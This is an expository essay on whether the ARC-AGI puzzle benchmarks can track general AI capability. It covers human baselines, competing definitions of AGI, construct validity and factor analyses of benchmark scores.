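# Using a single hard public benchmark to track general AI capability over time

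## Benchmarks, leaderboards and the proposal to follow just one

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs, mathematical problems or puzzles. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and a system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solved. A leaderboard is a public table of these scores, and the organisation that runs it adds new rows as companies release new models.

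A model needs other software, called a harness, to take such a test. The harness turns each task into a prompt, gives the model tools or a memory if the rules allow them, and shortens conversations that grow too long. The Standard harness that ARC Prize describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for instance, lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together, and changing the harness can change the score a great deal. Live Science, in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 62.7% on one benchmark with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a different harness.

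A percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how people score on the same test. A score of 40 per cent is poor on a test that most adults would pass, but remarkable on one that professors fail. Many benchmarks therefore come with a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same tasks under stated conditions. Both details matter because the people could be specialists or passers-by, and they could have had a minute or a week.

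Many readers of leaderboards want to know how far AI has come toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI with human-level general intelligence, though definitions differ. General capability, meaning how well a system does across many different kinds of task, is a matter of degree, and no leaderboard measures it directly. In *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (1 May 2025), Yarrow Bouchard proposed that readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI forecasts are a frequent subject, take a shortcut and watch the leaderboard of a single puzzle test, ARC-AGI-2.

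### What an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle looks like

ARC is short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, alongside the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. It publishes some of the tasks and holds back others, tests companies' models on them, keeps the leaderboards and organises an open competition with cash prizes. It launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025.

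Every task consists of grids of coloured cells, at most 30 by 30, in up to ten colours. The test-taker sees a few example pairs, typically two to five, each made up of an input grid and the resulting output grid. The same unstated rule, or combination of rules, links input to output in every pair. The test-taker has to work out the rule from these examples, with no explanation in words, and apply it to a new input grid to produce the missing output.

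*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives puzzle e3721c99 as its first example. Its grids contain coloured rectangles with holes in them, along with other shapes that also have holes. The rectangles work as a key. Each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes, so if the blue rectangle has two holes, every shape with two holes becomes blue. Nothing in the grid indicates that the rectangles are a key or that the holes should be counted. According to ARC Prize's launch post (2025), AI systems given tasks of this type tried checking for symmetry, mirroring and other transformations, and even recognised which elements were connected, but did not treat any part of the grid as a symbol for something else.

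People and models both get two attempts at each task. Some tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so a careful solver may need a second guess to find which of two readings is right. The second attempt also gives some protection against mistakes in the puzzles.

Solving the puzzle with the holes requires counting, telling objects apart and seeing which ones are inside others. Chollet and his co-authors restricted all the tasks to elementary knowledge of this sort. They did so, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, because unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill at a particular task, and a high score is then little evidence of how well the system copes with anything new. Questions in English would also put people and machines that had not learned English at a disadvantage.

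The tasks are hard for AI partly because of how the foundation chose them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the foundation removed the kinds of task that had been solved by brute-force program search, in which a computer tries huge numbers of candidate rules until one fits. It also wrote new tasks aimed at weaknesses of current systems: reading symbols, applying several interacting rules at once, and applying a rule differently depending on context.

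The description "easy for humans" also needs slight qualification. In January 2026, David Mathers commented under the forum post that he had tried the puzzle with the holes and could not solve it in a few minutes, despite having a doctorate from Oxford. Bouchard then tried it and missed one of the rules, though it seemed obvious afterwards.

### How people score

The foundation measured human performance by testing 407 members of the public, most of them in San Diego. They worked at computers in a conference room, at most 34 at a time, and were paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every task they solved. Chollet and colleagues report that, over 515 sessions between November 2024 and May 2025, participants made 13,405 attempts on candidate puzzles and succeeded in 62% of them. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. Participants came from many occupations, and their performance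 showed no clear relationship with occupation, mathematical background or programming skill.

Two figures from this exercise are often quoted, an average human score of 60% and the finding that people solved 100% of the tasks. The 60% is roughly what one ordinary person should expect to score. The 100% means that at least two people solved each task in the evaluation sets within two attempts, though usually not the same two people from task to task. The foundation had discarded every candidate task that fewer than two people solved, so a lower figure was hardly possible. ARC Prize lists the 100% as the score of a "human panel", which a hasty reader could easily mistake for a typical person's score.

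Even the average depends on how it is calculated. Chollet and colleagues also give 66%, the share of attempted test grids that people completed correctly, and 75%, which they get by aggregating the results task by task. The foundation's figures for the average time to complete a task also differ, from 2.7 minutes in the same paper to about 5 minutes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next test in the series. Whichever average score is used, ordinary people solved more than half of the puzzles in early 2025, while AI systems solved almost none.

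The leaderboard shows that gap in a chart of score against cost per task in dollars. The foundation added cost because it does not count exhaustive search as intelligence, and a low-cost solution is some evidence that the system did not search exhaustively. For these scores it uses a semi-private set of 120 tasks, which it does not publish but sends to companies' models when it tests them. Systems that outsiders submit go on a separate table, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Submitters report many of the scores there themselves, and the foundation does not vouch for them.

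### The forum post and its three claims

What prompted the post was a fresh set of results. On 22 April 2025 the foundation had published scores for two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. At its medium setting o3 solved 53% of the tasks in the older ARC-AGI-1 and about 3% of those in ARC-AGI-2, and o4-mini did slightly worse on the newer test. At around the same time the economist Tyler Cowen had declared that o3 was AGI. Bouchard thought that the 3% refuted him, and went on to recommend the leaderboard as a general instrument. The recommendation contains three claims, which are easy to run together:

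1. The ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard (and later that of its successor, ARC-AGI-3) quantifies progress toward AGI better than any other benchmark or metric that the author knew of.
2. A system that solves ARC-AGI-2 need not be AGI.
3. A system that fails to solve ARC-AGI-2 is not AGI.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others. A learner driver who fails the eyesight test is ruled out as a driver, but passing proves very little, and the exact result may be useless for telling good drivers from mediocre ones. Similarly, ARC-AGI-2 could be a sound entry requirement for AGI but a bad gauge of how far a system has got. It could also be a decent gauge even if some perfectly general intelligence happens to do badly on it.

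Bouchard supports the claim about measurement mainly by criticising the alternatives. Many popular benchmarks are in effect written exams, and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do well on these because they can draw on so much memorised material. ChatGPT would score well above the human average on an IQ test, and a chess program could play at grandmaster level in the 1990s, but Bouchard takes neither fact as a sign of general intelligence. Bouchard values ARC-AGI-2 because it is meant to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

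Bouchard then admits in the post to having no way to quantify intelligence, adding, "Unfortunately, no one does." Bouchard instead proposes watching problems that people find easy and the best models cannot solve. If models get better at these problems only slowly, or not at all, that counts as evidence against AGI in the near future. The claim about measurement is therefore only comparative, since the best gauge available could still be a poor one.

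Bouchard states outright, and repeats in the comments, that solving the test would not make a system AGI. For example, Bouchard had found that o4-mini could not play the word game hangman properly and took this as a sign that the model was far from AGI, but a later model would not be AGI just because it played hangman well.

The post's argument rests mainly on the claim that a model that fails the benchmark can't be AGI. Bouchard uses this claim to reject Cowen's declaration, and he expected it to rule out others, since people who had predicted AGI within a few years would be able to see on the leaderboard that the best models still failed simple puzzles. The reasoning is that anything with human-level general intelligence should be able to do what ordinary people can. But the post never says exactly what score counts as failing. Its title compares 3% with the human average of 60%, and a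 footnote uses 60% as the mark to watch for. Bouchard later explained that he chose 60% over the panel's 100% to go easy on the models. The foundation's own competition reserves its grand prize for 85%, a target that, according to Bouchard, the organisers call somewhat arbitrary. A model scoring 3% fails by any of these thresholds, but one scoring 70% would pass at 60% and fail at 85%.

### Why one leaderboard is attractive

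The comments on the post illustrate a good reason to use benchmarks. Ben West, another forum user, tried hangman with o4-mini and reported that it played fine. Bouchard had played twice, and in one game the model denied that there was a B in its word, then revealed the word as "butterfly". The two had used different prompts and had no agreed way to settle whether the model could play hangman. A benchmark provides one by fixing the tasks and scoring in advance and giving every model the same number of tries.

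A single leaderboard is also attractive because it produces one number, which anyone can look up and compare with last year's. ARC-AGI-2 was also hard in 2025, so scores had plenty of room to rise, although Chollet and colleagues advise against reading anything into scores below 5%, which may be the result of luck or of patterns that happen to fit. A model that fails a question about organic chemistry may simply lack the facts, but the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require no expertise, so it is hard to excuse a failure on one about counting holes in the same way.

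The foundation has encouraged this view of its test by describing ARC-AGI as "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". This claim is stronger than Bouchard's, and it comes from the organisation that makes the test. Bouchard seems to have become less confident since. In a January 2026 comment, Bouchard suggested that a benchmark may become less informative as AI companies give it more attention, and that one of the best measures is probably whether AI can do economically valuable work in the real world. That position is hard to reconcile with a recommendation to watch one puzzle leaderboard above everything else.

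Scores have risen enough since the post appeared that we can now examine all three claims. On 6 January 2026 Greg Colbourn, another commenter under Bouchard's post, noted that the top score on ARC-AGI-2 had reached 54%, eight months after the post reported o3's 3%. On the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% for the company's new model, though the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

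The order of these questions matters, because an early mistake undermines everything after it. The first question is what the score is supposed to show, and whose definition of general intelligence it is based on. The next is whether a single test can stand for many abilities, and whether a combined index or a measure based on task length would work better. The practical checks are then whether the questions, marking and human comparison are sound, whether the models have already seen the test, and whether they all took it under the same conditions. Comparing scores from different years, or drawing conclusions from a low or high score, makes sense only after these checks.

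## Deciding what the score is meant to show

Readers might draw four different conclusions from GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and each needs its own evidence. They might conclude that Astra is better than its rivals, or that AI has advanced quickly since March 2026, when the best models scored below 1%. They might also conclude that machines have come nearly two-thirds of the way to human intelligence, or that Astra can't be AGI because it fell so far short of full marks.

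Anyone who wants to rank today's models has to know that the models took the test under the same conditions and that the gap between their scores is too large to be luck. If the ranking is to guide a purchase, the tasks should also resemble the buyer's work. Ranking the models doesn't require knowing how people score on the test or whether it has anything to do with intelligence.

Tracking growth means following the frontier score, the best score by any system at a given date. This requires a test that stays equally hard from year to year and leaves room for scores to rise. It also requires some assurance that scores rise because models have become more capable, and not because companies have prepared them for this sort of puzzle. Accurate rankings do not provide that assurance, because if every company prepares its models equally, the order can be right every month even when most of the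 rise in scores comes from preparation.

A test must meet more requirements if it is meant to measure the distance to human-level intelligence. One end of the scale has to represent human-level intelligence, and it must be clear whether going from 30% to 60% is as much progress as going from 60% to 90%. The tasks also have to cover most of what separates machines from people. Chess shows why this coverage matters. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that in 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell associated chess with planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, because people use all of these when they play. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching through possible moves. Chess results had ranked programs and tracked their improvement well, but neither Deep Blue nor the knowledge gained in building it was useful beyond similar board games.

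A benchmark can be much cruder if it is meant only as a hurdle that any AGI must clear. It works as long as anything with human-level general intelligence would pass it, though that premise needs its own defence. In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini scored too low on ARC-AGI-2 for anyone to tell which model was better, but both had plainly failed.

Bouchard's claim that the leaderboard quantifies progress toward AGI involves both tracking growth and measuring distance. But the post's main reason, that ordinary people solve these puzzles and models do not, mostly supports using the test as a hurdle. It is evidence that the models lack something, but it doesn't establish how much they lack or whether the later rise from 3% to 54% closed half of the gap.

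### Four meanings of general intelligence

We can't measure how far a system is from general intelligence, or set a threshold for it, without defining it. The ARC-AGI series uses Chollet's definition, in which a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the new situations differ from those it practised on (the generalisation difficulty). If two systems reach the same level of skill after the same amount of practice, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent.

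On this view, skill alone proves little. Chollet imagines a program that stores a vast table of situations in a video game, each with the right move, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough entries it would play very well, though it would have learned nothing it could use elsewhere. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

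ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. It uses humans as the standard because Chollet denies that human intelligence is general in any absolute sense. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but they do worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest known rules of thumb.

*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary on Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether that is all people ordinarily mean by the word. The doubt seems reasonable, because a retired judge who takes months to learn new software may still strike everyone as highly intelligent.

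The score could instead be meant to show breadth of competence. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that evaluators measure how well a model does across many tasks rather than how intelligent it is. It defines a model's generality as the expected value of *f*(*t*), the model's performance on task *t* on a scale from 0 to 1, when tasks are drawn from a probability distribution *Q*. This is the model's average performance, with each task weighted by how likely it is to come up. A model can score well on this measure without learning anything new. But somebody has to choose *Q*, and one made up mostly of programming tasks will favour different models from one made up mostly of legal questions.

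An average can also hide where a model is weak. Scores of 90, 90 and 0 on three abilities have the same mean as three scores of 60. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore replaces the simple mean with a family of measures that differ in how much a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Dhar and colleagues raise a related concern about difficulty, which is that a model that fails only on trivial tasks could have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest.

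Psychologists often use "general intelligence" in another sense, to mean a statistical common factor. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of intelligence test tended to do well on others that seemed unrelated, and he suggested that a single factor, which he called *g*, explained the pattern. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and basketball would also correlate, and a statistician could extract a fitness factor from them, but even a very fit person could not survive on Venus. Finding a common factor among AI models would show that their abilities rise and fall together, but not that any model was close to human level.

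Finally, many people use AGI to mean a system that could do most paid work. ARC Prize considers this a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system skill at particular jobs without making it better at learning new ones. An employer, though, may care very little how efficiently the system learned the job, as long as it can do it.

In March 2026, these meanings led to opposite judgments of AI models, which were doing well at paid work in at least one profession but were very inefficient at learning something new. The foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that AI coding tools had become commercially successful and were set to transform software engineering, but that the best models scored below 1% on the new test, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game for themselves. The foundation's explanation is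 that current models can automate a field if their training covers it and it offers an exact check of whether an answer is right. Programming satisfies both conditions. Astra's later score narrowed the contrast, but the earlier results had already shown that success at paid work doesn't guarantee a high score on learning.

The choice of definition can therefore settle an argument about whether AGI has arrived. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several kinds of definition to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The skill-acquisition and psychometric definitions did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the selecting and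 scoring alone, with evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not last. The disagreement among the definitions is harder to dismiss, and it affects Bouchard's reply to Tyler Cowen, because a score of 3% refutes the claim that o3 was AGI only if Cowen's definition of AGI requires the ability to solve these puzzles.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Once we have picked a meaning, we still need to know whether the test measures it. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure its construct validity. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, give the example of LinkedIn, which tells people who finish its puzzles quickly that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. A sudoku race has low construct validity as a test of intelligence. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability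 Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what construct validity requires.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a property such as reasoning gets its meaning from its place in a web of relations, which they called a nomological network. A theory of reasoning might predict that it correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers then check whether scores on a reasoning test correlate with measures of related abilities (convergent analysis) but not with measures of unrelated ones (discriminant analysis). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

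To apply this account to ARC-AGI, we would check whether scores rise and fall with other measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge. Chollet set a similar standard in 2019, when he wrote that the makers of a benchmark should establish how success on it relates statistically to success on a range of real-world tasks. For ARC itself, he instead offered an analogy with IQ tests, which resemble ARC and predict how well people do at other cognitive tasks. This is weak support by his own reasoning. He argues in the same paper that skill at chess indicates intelligence in people, who have to use their general intelligence to acquire it, but that we can't assume the same of machines.

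Dhar and colleagues offer some evidence against ARC-AGI as a general measure. They compared models' ARC-AGI scores with their positions on LMArena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, and found that models that scored higher on ARC-AGI did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. A defender of ARC-AGI could reply that giving answers people like and solving novel puzzles are different abilities, so a mismatch is unsurprising. Freiesleben acknowledges that such a mismatch could be the fault of the test, the theory or both, but thinks that with AI benchmarks we should usually suspect the test first.

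Cronbach and Meehl's account also counts against treating one type of puzzle as the whole of an ability. In the leading psychological theory of cognitive abilities, reasoning includes continuing sequences, drawing logical conclusions and planning several steps ahead. ARC-AGI-2's puzzles use many different rules but only one format. If the benchmark omits important parts of fluid intelligence, it has the flaw psychologists call construct underrepresentation.

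Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, shifted attention from the test to the conclusions that people draw from it. If a model solves 54% of the hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-2, we might infer that it would solve about 54% of similar new tasks, then that it copes fairly well with unfamiliar problems in general, and then that it is closer to AGI than last year's models. Careful sampling would support only the first of these inferences. Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane's account gives little help in working out what "copes well with unfamiliar problems" means. I think the objection is fair, but the account is still useful to readers of leaderboards because it requires them to write down their conclusion before looking for evidence.

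Denny Borsboom's account is stricter. The property has to exist, and differences in it have to cause the differences in scores. Even large correlations are not enough. For ARC-AGI, this would mean that models have some amount of fluid intelligence and that having more of it raises their scores. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show why this demand is hard to meet, since the large difference between them came from the harness, not the model. If the intelligence belongs to the model and harness together, the leaderboard does not measure the intelligence of a model. Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's demand is too strong for language models. Researchers who study the inner workings of these models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow matters, such as addition or the location of a city, and nothing that clearly corresponds to reasoning.

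A less ambitious check would still be informative. The best models now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether they have learned each puzzle's rule as a skill they can reuse in closely related tasks. A person who understands a rule can normally use it in such tasks as well as in the original puzzle.

### How well benchmark makers check validity

Most benchmark makers leave at least part of this work undone. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Keyword searches and an automated filter reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected and assessed 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

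The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their tasks from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models, which is a serious weakness in benchmarks used for ranking. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

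Bean and colleagues show that choosing benchmark tasks for convenience can make scores misleading. If a benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score then doesn't predict how well a model will do with larger numbers, on which language models perform worse.

The percentages are somewhat rough. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, and the reviewers' agreement was moderate (an average of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. By the standards of this group, though, ARC-AGI does well in some respects. Its makers define intelligence, list the knowledge the puzzles assume and test people on the same tasks. They have done less to show that the scores predict anything outside the puzzles.

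### Whether a finite test can represent general ability

A more radical criticism is that better checks would not help, because no benchmark could measure general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares such benchmarks to a museum in the children's book that inspired its title. The museum, which the Muppet Grover visits, claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are an arbitrary collection, including one for carrots and one for things found on a wall, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

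Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks of general ability are like this museum. A general ability has no fixed limits, but any dataset is finite and was made by particular people for particular purposes. They examined two influential examples. For GLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding, the developers collected 30 proposals from colleagues and chose among them partly on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, drew 45% of its images from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues argue that enlarging a dataset would not solve the problem, just as extra rooms would not complete Grover's museum. They recommend using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. They set AGI aside, but if their argument holds for general tests of language or vision, it should hold at least as well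 for tests of general intelligence.

A test can sample an ability without containing all of it, just as pollsters estimate the views of millions of voters by asking a thousand. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark's tasks as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. But pollsters know which population they are sampling, while nobody has a list of all the tasks a person could learn. Chollet deliberately did not formally define even the set of possible ARC puzzles. A good sample can therefore support conclusions about a limited area, such as school arithmetic, far better than conclusions about intelligence as a whole.

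A better reply for ARC-AGI is that a test can target a known gap. A blood test for iron deficiency is useful if the deficiency is real and matters, even though the test doesn't represent health in general. Similarly, puzzles that people solve and models do not could reveal an important deficiency without representing every human ability. ARC-AGI also avoids part of the complaint about arbitrary tasks, because its designers based it on a theory of the basic knowledge that people have at birth or acquire very early, such as the idea that objects hold together.

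This reply supports treating the test as one that an AGI must pass, provided that the deficiency really is incompatible with AGI. It gives much less support for using the score to measure how far a system is from AGI. A doctor can't judge from a patient's iron level how far the patient is from perfect health, since several other things may be wrong.

### From fluid intelligence to a "residual gap"

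ARC-AGI began as a proposed measure of general intelligence, but the foundation now describes it largely as a test for gaps. In 2019 Chollet argued that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence" and allow fair comparisons between people and machines. He suggested that a program able to solve ARC at human level could use a handful of demonstrations to learn tasks across a range close to that of human thought. *ARC-AGI-3* gives its goal as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which the foundation calls a moving target that requires new versions of the test as AI improves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, similarly speaks of pointing toward AGI and identifying what is still needed to achieve it.

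Critics could understandably accuse Chollet of moving the goalposts. By January 2025 OpenAI's reasoning models had made a breakthrough on the first ARC test. That month he wrote on the social network Bluesky that the test had been the most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible, and that passing it revealed little about how close a system was to human intelligence. That is a much smaller claim than he made in 2019. Another worry is that if the designers of the ARC series look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and replace each test once AI has mastered it, they will keep finding gaps for as long as they can think of such tasks, and success on any one version will never count as the arrival of AGI.

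Chollet has a reasonable answer to part of this. He warned in 2019 that his claims for ARC were "highly speculative" and might prove completely wrong, particularly if the test turned out to be open to unintelligent shortcuts. He compared those claims to Newell's disappointed hopes for chess. His definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills has not changed. If the aim is to measure what AI still lacks, the test has to change as AI improves. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the three versions this way, with each one addressing limitations that progress on the previous version had revealed. The series could also end, since the designers might one day fail to find anything that people do easily and AI does not.

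In his original paper, Chollet also answered the more general complaint that people move the goalposts for AI. He argued that people who see a machine master chess and then deny that it is intelligent are not being unfair, because skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence. He allowed one exception, for a task that itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range, and ARC was supposed to come close to that. His answer defends the definition of intelligence, which has not changed, better than it defends the test, because ARC's makers now say that passing it shows less than Chollet originally hoped.

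The more modest aim, measuring a residual gap, is easier to defend, but ARC Prize doesn't always keep to it. It still calls ARC-AGI the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence, which sounds like a claim to measure all of that progress. If the test measures a residual gap, a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would mean at most that AI had closed the gap its designers had identified by early 2026. It wouldn't show how many other gaps there are.

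## Testing whether one benchmark can stand for many abilities

A narrow benchmark can still indicate general ability if models that do well on it also do well on most other tasks. Vocabulary tests work this way for people. Knowing rare words is of little use in itself, but people who know many of them tend to do well on other mental tests too. If ARC-AGI scores tracked other abilities in the same way, one leaderboard would show roughly how AI was doing on all of them. Anyone with a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks can check whether they do.

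### The calculation on invented scores

Suppose six models have taken three benchmarks. The models and all the scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Released | Exam questions | Coding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 2023 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| D | 2026 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 70 | 50 |

The next step is to correlate the table's columns. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together exactly in step, 0 means they show no such relation, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises. The exam and coding scores correlate at 0.93, the coding and puzzle scores at 0.79, and the exam and puzzle scores at 0.71. With correlations this high, a single number per model might replace most of the table.

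Principal component analysis finds the best such number. It rescales the columns to have the same average and spread, then computes the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In this table the weights are nearly equal, at 0.58 for the exam, 0.60 for coding and 0.55 for the puzzles. This sum, called the first principal component, accounts for 87% of the variation. (The 87% is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, 2.62, divided by the number of benchmarks, 3.) A second component, uncorrelated with the first, accounts for another 10%.

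Puzzle scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the first component, but this overstates how well the puzzle test alone tracks other abilities, because the component is calculated partly from the puzzle scores. The correlation between the puzzle scores and the average of the exam and coding scores is 0.76.

Researchers also have to decide how many components to keep, since even random numbers have a largest component. In a parallel analysis, they generate many random tables the same size as the real one, then keep only the components larger than at least 95% of their random counterparts. Six models would be far too few for this method.

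Many studies use a related method called factor analysis. It separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one, and infers factors like Spearman's *g* from the shared part. Its percentages often refer only to the shared variation, so they are not directly comparable with percentages from a principal component analysis.

### One dimension dominates real scores too

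Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which use only the order of the models, for a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's methods paragraph swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

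Rank correlations ignore the size of the gaps between models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on all three ARC-AGI tests. For nine models that it dates to October and November 2026, the rank correlation between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 works out at 0.88. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% and 97.46%. On ARC-AGI-2 alone, the two models would look fairly close. Some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 may come from the harness, as it did with Astra, but the example shows that even tests from the same series can rank models similarly and still produce very different gaps between them.

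Epoch also compared each benchmark with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. The median correlation was 0.90, but the correlations for individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. These figures are somewhat inflated, like the 0.89 in the invented example, because every benchmark is an input to the index. With such a wide range, the high median doesn't show that a particular benchmark correlates strongly with the index.

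Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index, and the first component captured about half of the variation. All the benchmarks listed for that component had positive weights of similar size. Many models had no scores on many of the tests, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from the nearest matches in the data.

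Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, avoided estimating missing scores by using only model configurations with scores on all twelve of his benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as a particular amount of reasoning before it answers. He found 96 of them on a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, while random data of the same size would rarely produce one above 1.79. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, which random data could easily exceed.

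David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had already reported this pattern in 2024. Across 591 language models and twelve tests, one factor accounted for around 66% of the variation in results, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Ilić and Gignac called what the models had achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, which ARC-AGI's designers set out to measure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) later found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

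Researchers agree much less about the remaining variation. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but up to three components are larger than chance would produce. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) selects four dimensions. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three and eight, and explains that the number depends on both the data and the rule for keeping factors.

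The "ARC" in the four-dimension study, as in many older tables of scores, is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, not ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is not among Zhu's twelve benchmarks or the dozen that make up 80% of the weight in Epoch's first component. The evidence that one dimension dominates comes largely from other tests, so we can't assume it extends to ARC-AGI.

### How release dates inflate the agreement

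Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are compared. Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Its data for one measure run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and it would be hard to devise a sensible test that the older model would win. Krakauer likewise explains the correlations by noting that models go from bad at everything to good at everything over time. Epoch expects more disagreement on a long-text reading test whose results cover only models released since December 2024.

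The invented table has this problem. Every 2026 model beats every 2023 model on all three tests, which raises all the correlations. One way to remove this effect is to subtract from each score the average for models released in the same year. The correlation between exam and coding scores then falls from 0.93 to 0.50. The correlation between exam and puzzle scores falls from 0.71 to −1, because models released in the same year rank in exactly the opposite order on those two tests.

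These numbers are deliberately extreme. The puzzle scores alone correctly show that AI improved between 2023 and 2026, but someone using them to choose among the 2026 models would have picked D, which has the lowest average of the three.

Zhu made a similar adjustment to real scores. He estimated how each benchmark's scores rose with release date, subtracted that trend and repeated the factor analysis on what remained. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. Zhu had decided beforehand that the drop should be at least 15 points to support his hypothesis, and he reported that the result fell short. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. When he kept one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points.

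After the adjustment, parallel analysis still found one factor. Release dates alone therefore don't seem to explain the common dimension, although a curve fitted to them accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. The adjusted figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because newer models really are more capable and subtracting the trend removes some real improvement along with anything misleading.

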